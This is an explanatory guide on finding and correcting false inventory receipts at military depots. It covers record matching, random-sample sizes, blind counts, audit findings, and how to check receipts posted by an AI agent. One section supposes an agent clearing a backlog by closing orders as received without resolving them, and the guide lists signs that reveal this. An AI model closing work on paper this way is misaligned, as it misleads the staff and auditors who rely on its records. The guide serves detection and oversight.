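Even a good brake test shows only how the brakes perform at that moment. A loose fitting may hold during the test and drip overnight, so someone should check behind the wheel for fluid the next morning. A field unit without a roller tester can have a second person watch the truck make a hard stop on a straight, flat road. The observer would see whether the truck still pulls to one side, and the driver would feel a soft pedal, but the unit would have no measurements to compare later.

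Figures recorded during tests can help explain an accident. One of the howitzers in Kuwait had a brake fire when the contractor moved it in June 2022. A battalion official blamed leaking brake fluid, while a specialist from the repair team thought the contractor had probably failed to release the parking brake. Results from a leak check and a brake test the day before would have helped settle the question.

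The easiest second inspector to find for the truck is the driver who reported the fault. The driver knows how the truck pulled and has good reason to refuse it if it still does. After the mechanic's test, the driver can try the brakes at low speed inside the base and sign for the truck's return, so that a second person confirms the repair, as the recipient confirms a delivery. The agent can send the request and keep the truck off the ready list until the driver answers.

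## Finding and correcting false records by count and sample

Even a base that requires a count before every receipt will end up with some false receipts. Storekeepers copy quantities from packing lists, agents misread emails, and some entries were made before the safeguards existed. To find false records, staff can compare records with each other and then inspect some of the goods. Software can compare the records for every order quickly, but inspecting goods is slow, so most of the method is about choosing which goods to inspect.

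### Matching orders, shipments and receipts

The comparison needs three lists for the same period, linked by document number: what the unit ordered, what suppliers shipped and what the unit posted as received.

| Order | Shipment | Receipt | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | The goods are late or lost, or nobody has posted them |
| Yes | None | Yes | An agent posted the receipt from a forecast, or the shipment message went astray |
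| None | Yes | Yes | The goods were for another unit, or someone mistyped the document number |
| Yes | One | Two | Someone posted the receipt twice, or the shipment came in two parts |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The records agree, but the receipt may still be false |

This kind of matching can reveal many errors without a physical inspection. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) describes errors the US Army found when it pulled data from many of its systems into one. Staff entering serial numbers for vehicles under maintenance had sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero, and the maintenance system had registered each mistyped number as a new vehicle, so the records showed more trucks than the Army owned. Officials also found that the records still listed stock that units had already used.

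American depots match their records every day. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Physical Inventory Control* (2024), each warehouse sends the owner of the stock its closing balance and the number of transactions reflected in it. The owner has seven working days to look for delayed or duplicate messages that would explain a mismatch. If it finds none, it adopts the warehouse's figure.

That rule is reasonable as long as the warehouse's figure comes from a count. If the figure comes from an agent's false receipt, the owner's record will soon contain the same error. Matching can't find false receipts based on real shipping documents, so they belong in the last row of the table.

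### Receipts with no count behind them

Next, staff or software look for a count sheet, scale reading or scan of the goods made before each receipt was entered, and list the receipts that lack this physical confirmation. An agent can compile this list if it works from the dock's records and not from the receipts themselves.

A depot might post 5,000 receipts in a month, with a count or a reading for 4,600 of them and only a carrier's notice, or nothing, for the other 400. If 50 receipts are false and 40 are among the 400, one in ten of the unconfirmed receipts is false, compared with one in 460 of the rest. At half an hour each, counting all 400 would take 200 hours and find most of the false receipts. The depot should still check some of the 4,600, because a storekeeper may have filled in a count sheet without counting.

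The Defense Logistics Agency's rules similarly direct counting towards likely discrepancies, controlled items and parts that weapon systems depend on, because counting everything costs too much. But the rules don't allow sampling for some goods. Depots must count all their small arms, narcotics and top secret items every year, and one category of missiles and rockets twice a year. Sampling isn't enough for these goods because it could estimate the error rate accurately and still miss a stolen missile.

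### How many receipts to check

For everything else, a random sample shows roughly how common false receipts are. If a fraction *p* of receipts is false, the chance that a randomly chosen one is genuine is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them are all genuine is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

*chance of catching at least one false receipt = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record. The last column assumes each count takes half an hour.

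| Share of receipts that are false | Checks needed | Hours of counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 |

Suppose the depot spends about a month of one person's time checking 300 of its 5,000 receipts and finds none false. Some of the unchecked receipts could still be false. If 1 percent of all the receipts were false, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1 percent, or anywhere from zero to about 50 false receipts. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the rate.

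If the 300 checks find three false receipts, the best estimate is again 1 percent, but the plausible range is about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or 10 to 145 receipts in the month. The depot's staff now know that they have a problem and roughly how big it is, but not where the other false receipts are.

Sampling saves less work in small storerooms. A storeroom that records 400 deliveries a month, four of them falsely, would have to check 211 of those records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. It could spread the checks over several months, but only if the agent stays the same during that time.

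The earlier sample no longer applies once the agent is updated, because its result describes the old version, working under that month's instructions on that month's deliveries. A new version might read split shipments differently and get every one of them wrong. Clerks change their habits too, but a whole storeroom of them rarely does so overnight. After an update, the depot could hold the agent's first 59 receipts until someone has counted the goods. That would probably reveal an error rate of 5 percent or more before the agent had posted thousands of entries, provided those deliveries included difficult kinds such as split shipments.

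The sample also has to be random. A storekeeper who chooses what to count will tend to pick the nearest shelf and the items that are easy to count. Software should draw the document numbers, and the agent whose entries are being tested should not draw them or see them in advance.

### Counting before anyone uses the goods

On the day a pallet arrives, anyone can check whether it holds 200 filters. Three weeks later, the filters are on a shelf with older stock, and mechanics have taken some of them. A count then tests whether the opening stock, plus receipts, minus issues, equals what is on the shelf. If the shelf is 50 filters short, the pallet may have arrived 50 short, or a mechanic may have taken 50 without telling anyone. Rations may all have been eaten by then, leaving nothing to count.

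Late checks therefore miss some false receipts. If they catch only half of the false receipts in the sample, the formula has to use a rate of 0.5 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and the depot needs 598 checks instead of 299. The depot would do better to draw the sample every day. Three hundred checks a month is about 14 per working day, and staff can do each one within a day of the posting, while the goods are still together.

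Checking the receipt itself, and not just the stock balance, also avoids a problem with tolerances. In the Defense Logistics Agency's yearly accuracy test, depots may treat a record as correct if it is within 10 percent of the count, for items with more than 50 in stock and a total value under $50,000. If a depot has 3,000 filters and a false receipt for 200 more raises its record to 3,200, the record still passes. The tolerance is unsuitable for finding false receipts, though it makes sense for measuring general accuracy, where small discrepancies aren't worth a long search.

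### Blind counts

A counter who knows that the record shows 200 is likely to find 200, because they may assume they missed a box if they reach 190, or stop at 200 with a carton still unopened. The Defense Logistics Agency requires all physical counts to be blind, which means that counters receive the part number, description, condition and location but not the recorded quantity. If a depot can't keep the quantity from them, it has to use another safeguard, such as closer supervision or counting in pairs. GAO's guide to inventory counts also lists blind counting among its key factors.

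An agent makes it easier to break this rule by accident. An agent that prints the count sheets might include the balance to help the counter, or a counter might ask it how many items there should be. The simplest fix is to deny the agent that prepares the sheets access to the balances. Before anyone compares a count with the record, the counter should also enter it in a file that the agent cannot change.

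Recounts can bring back the bias toward the record. Most storerooms recount only when the first count disagrees with the record, so they recheck a careful count that exposes a false receipt but not a careless one that happens to match. Recounting a few of the matches would show how often they accept a careless count.

A false receipt can also affect whether staff count at all. If an owner asks for a special count of an item that the depot counted within the past 90 days, the rules call for first trying to work out the right balance from the transaction history. That saves labour when the cause is a lost message. But a false receipt for 200 filters is part of the history, so the calculation would reproduce the error. Inventory managers can skip this step if they have recorded back orders for the item, but a false receipt can prevent those back orders from being opened, as in the example of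 the empty shelf.

### Comparing agents with people

A depot that finds false receipts will want to know whether the agent or the staff wrote them. If the agent and the staff use separate accounts, the depot can sample receipts from each account and have the same people count the stock for both samples, without telling them who wrote which entry.

False receipts are rare, so it takes many checks to compare the agent's accuracy with the storekeepers'. If the depot checked 300 entries from each, it might find nine false ones from the agent and three from the storekeepers. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven even if the two were equally accurate. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a real difference between false-entry rates of 3 percent and 1 percent, the depot would need to check about 770 entries from each, which would take about 770 hours of counting in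 all. Several bases that use the same version of the agent could share that work.

The comparison is also unfair if the agent and the storekeepers handle different deliveries. An agent that handles only routine deliveries may look better than storekeepers who deal with everything it can't match. Assigning deliveries at random for a few weeks would solve this. The depot should also compare the sizes of the errors, not just their number.

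### When the backlog suddenly shrinks

A base might have 500 overdue orders in May, put an agent to work on them in June, and have 80 left in July. The total would be the same whether the agent wrote to every carrier and found out what happened to the other 420 orders or closed them without finding out.

| Where to look | If the agent resolved the orders | If the agent just closed them |
|---|---|---|
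| Outcomes | A mixture of receipts, shortages, losses and cancellations | Nearly all "received in full" |
| Evidence | A count or reading from before each closure | Carriers' notices, or nothing |
| Timing | Spread out, as replies came in | In batches, or just before a report was due |
| Claims for lost goods | More at first | Fewer |
| Requests the storeroom can't fill | Fewer | The same, or more |

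Outcomes are the quickest to check. In any large group of overdue orders, some will be lost or short, so a backlog cleared entirely by full receipts is suspicious. The evidence in the last row is harder to distort because it comes from people who went to the shelf for the item. The Defense Logistics Agency's goal is for depot warehouses to deny no more than 1 percent of release orders for lack of stock. If denials rise while the backlog falls, some of the newly recorded stock probably doesn't exist.

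None of these signs is conclusive. A good month may include a ship that brought 300 late orders, all complete. To check, the base can pick 59 of the 420 closures at random and look for the goods. If 5 percent or more of the closures are false, it will probably find at least one. It should do this before the units use whatever arrived.

The Pentagon's audit results show that a count of problems can fall for different reasons. DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), from the Pentagon's inspector general, reports that auditors of the department's separate parts issued 2,485 findings in fiscal 2025, 427 fewer than the year before. Some of that drop was probably real improvement. Each year auditors also list department-wide "material weaknesses", which are faults in controls serious enough that a major error in the accounts could go unnoticed. The inspector general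 closed one of these, concerning security assistance accounts, after managers showed that the accounts didn't belong in the department's statements and the accounts were removed. The inspector general accepted the removal as proper, but it didn't make anyone's records more accurate.

The Pentagon also plans to merge 25 separate audit opinions into eight, so the number of failing units could drop without any unit improving. The summary table in the Department of War's *Other Information*, part of its 2025 financial report, sensibly has separate columns for weaknesses that the department resolved and those it consolidated. A supply report could likewise give separate totals for orders closed after a count, orders closed as lost and orders closed on paper only.

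### What large counts have found

In October 2004 the US Army sent 14 teams, 90 people in all, to count every container at its camps in Kuwait. They opened each one, checked and recorded its contents, and attached a gold tag. Stars and Stripes reported that they had counted 17,457 containers and found about three dozen that units passing through had lost. One held parts for a rocket launcher, and another held empty ammunition boxes worth $250,000.

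The count found one lost container for roughly every 485 opened. About 1,000 of the containers were overdue rentals, with late fees of up to $20 a day each, and returning them would save about $6 million a year. Three months' work by all 90 people would cost about $2.3 million, assuming $100,000 per person per year, so the savings on late fees alone could have justified the count. The lost containers went missing despite the rule requiring electronic tags.

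A random sample would have been much cheaper but would have missed most of this. A sample of 300 containers would more likely than not have included none of the lost ones. Sampling can estimate how inaccurate the records are, but recovering the rocket launcher parts required opening the container that held them.

Counting and sampling both require a complete list of the property, and the Pentagon doesn't have one for property that contractors hold. DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD Efforts to Remediate Financial Statement Material Weaknesses* (2025) covers government-owned parts, test equipment and items under repair at contractors' sites. The department last estimated their value in 2014, at $220 billion or more, and GAO thought even that was far too low. Auditors first reported the weakness in fiscal 2001, and the department postponed its deadline for fixing it seven times between 2003 and 2020.

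The department's design for these records is reasonable. When a service ships parts to a contractor, the contractor confirms receipt in a shared system, and that confirmation closes the in-transit entry in the service's property record. But in 2024 only one of the services' seven property systems connected directly to the shared system, so staff had to enter the data by hand in the other six.

Records of spare parts for the F-35 fighter are worse. Two main contractors manage and distribute the parts. In June 2024 the Pentagon excused one of them from entering its share in the shared system until December 2026 and let it use its own records. According to MOAA's *Pentagon Fails Another Annual Audit*, auditors of the 2025 accounts found that the Pentagon had failed to report assets in the global spares pool and had not recorded the property accurately.

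Auditors can find false receipts by choosing parts from the government's records and looking for them on the contractor's shelves. That sample can't include parts missing from the records, so a base that also suspects its agent of failing to post goods needs a second sample, in which auditors choose parts on the shelves and look for them in the records.

More than 1,600 auditors worked on the 2025 audit, and seven of the weaknesses they found concerned keeping track of property, including the F-35 programme, inventory, operating supplies and contractor-held property. The department failed again in November 2026, for the ninth year in a row, although 14 of its 25 reporting units passed, up from 11, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). A fighting force can earn a clean result, as GAO notes the Marine Corps has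 done every year since fiscal 2023.

The Pentagon now uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to automate reconciliations and documentation. Jules Hurst, its chief financial officer, calls passing the audit "a time problem" and says that AI lets auditors test more data. Testing more data should help with errors like the duplicate trucks, but it does much less for false receipts. The *n* in the detection formula is the number of times somebody looked at the goods, and comparing more records doesn't increase it.

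### Correcting a false receipt

When a count shows that 200 filters never arrived, the quickest correction is an inventory adjustment that sets the stock balance to zero. The rules allow this, and it makes the record match the shelf, but it also records that the filters disappeared from the storeroom. As a result, nobody will ask the carrier about them, and the storekeeper may have to explain a loss that happened at sea.

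Reversing the false receipt is more accurate. The Defense Logistics Agency's manual lets a receiving unit reverse a receipt with the same type of message that posted it, adding a reason code where one applies. The services' systems may not all handle that message the same way. The original entry stays in the history beside the reversal, whereas deleting it would remove the best clue to what caused the error. Staff should attach the count sheet, the name of the person who approved the change and the document that misled the agent.

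A reversal also has to restore the due-in record, so that the unit can report the filters missing and claim a credit. Restoring the due-in record complicates reordering. In the earlier example, the reorder point was 150 and the record showed 200 filters that didn't exist.

| Correction | On hand | Due in | Inventory position | Does the software reorder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | No |
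| Adjust the balance to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reverse the receipt and restore the due-in record | 0 | 200 | 200 | No |
| Reverse, then report the shipment lost and remove it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Reversing the entry does not refill the shelf or prompt the software to reorder. Whoever reverses it should find out the same day whether the shipment is still on its way. If nobody knows, they should order the filters by hand, even though the unit may end up with too many.

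The unit also has to tell the supplier and the finance office about the false receipt, and mark in the demand history the days when the shelf was empty.

### Finding the others

An agent that has recorded one false receipt has probably recorded others. Supply staff call the search for an error's cause "causative research". It is easier with an agent than with a clerk because the agent has a log, whereas a clerk may not remember what they read three weeks earlier.

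The depot in the earlier example found three false receipts in a sample of 300. If the log shows that all three were for split shipments, and that the agent posted the whole order when the first part arrived, the depot can skip another random sample and search the log for every split shipment that this version of the agent handled. If there were 140 that month, counting them all would take 70 hours and would find every false receipt with that cause where the goods are still there to count. The search should also cover earlier months, back to when the agent began to work this way.

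Sometimes a pattern of false records has a cause outside the agent. For example, a carrier may have started sending delivery notices when the truck leaves instead of when it arrives, and clerks who rely on those notices will make the same mistake. The depot should check whether clerks' entries show the same pattern before it blames the software.

*Causative Research*, a page from an older Navy manual, tells local managers to hold a quarterly briefing on the causes of errors. That schedule was frequent enough for clerks, but an agent that posts 5,000 receipts a month would post another 15,000 between briefings. The depot should therefore stop the agent from posting the affected kind of receipt as soon as the cause is clear, and let it continue its other work.

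After someone changes the agent's instructions, the depot needs a new sample to see whether the change worked. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's rules, a depot that draws another sample after one fails may not reuse the same items or a subset of them. Those records have already been corrected, so they would pass whether or not the agent had improved.
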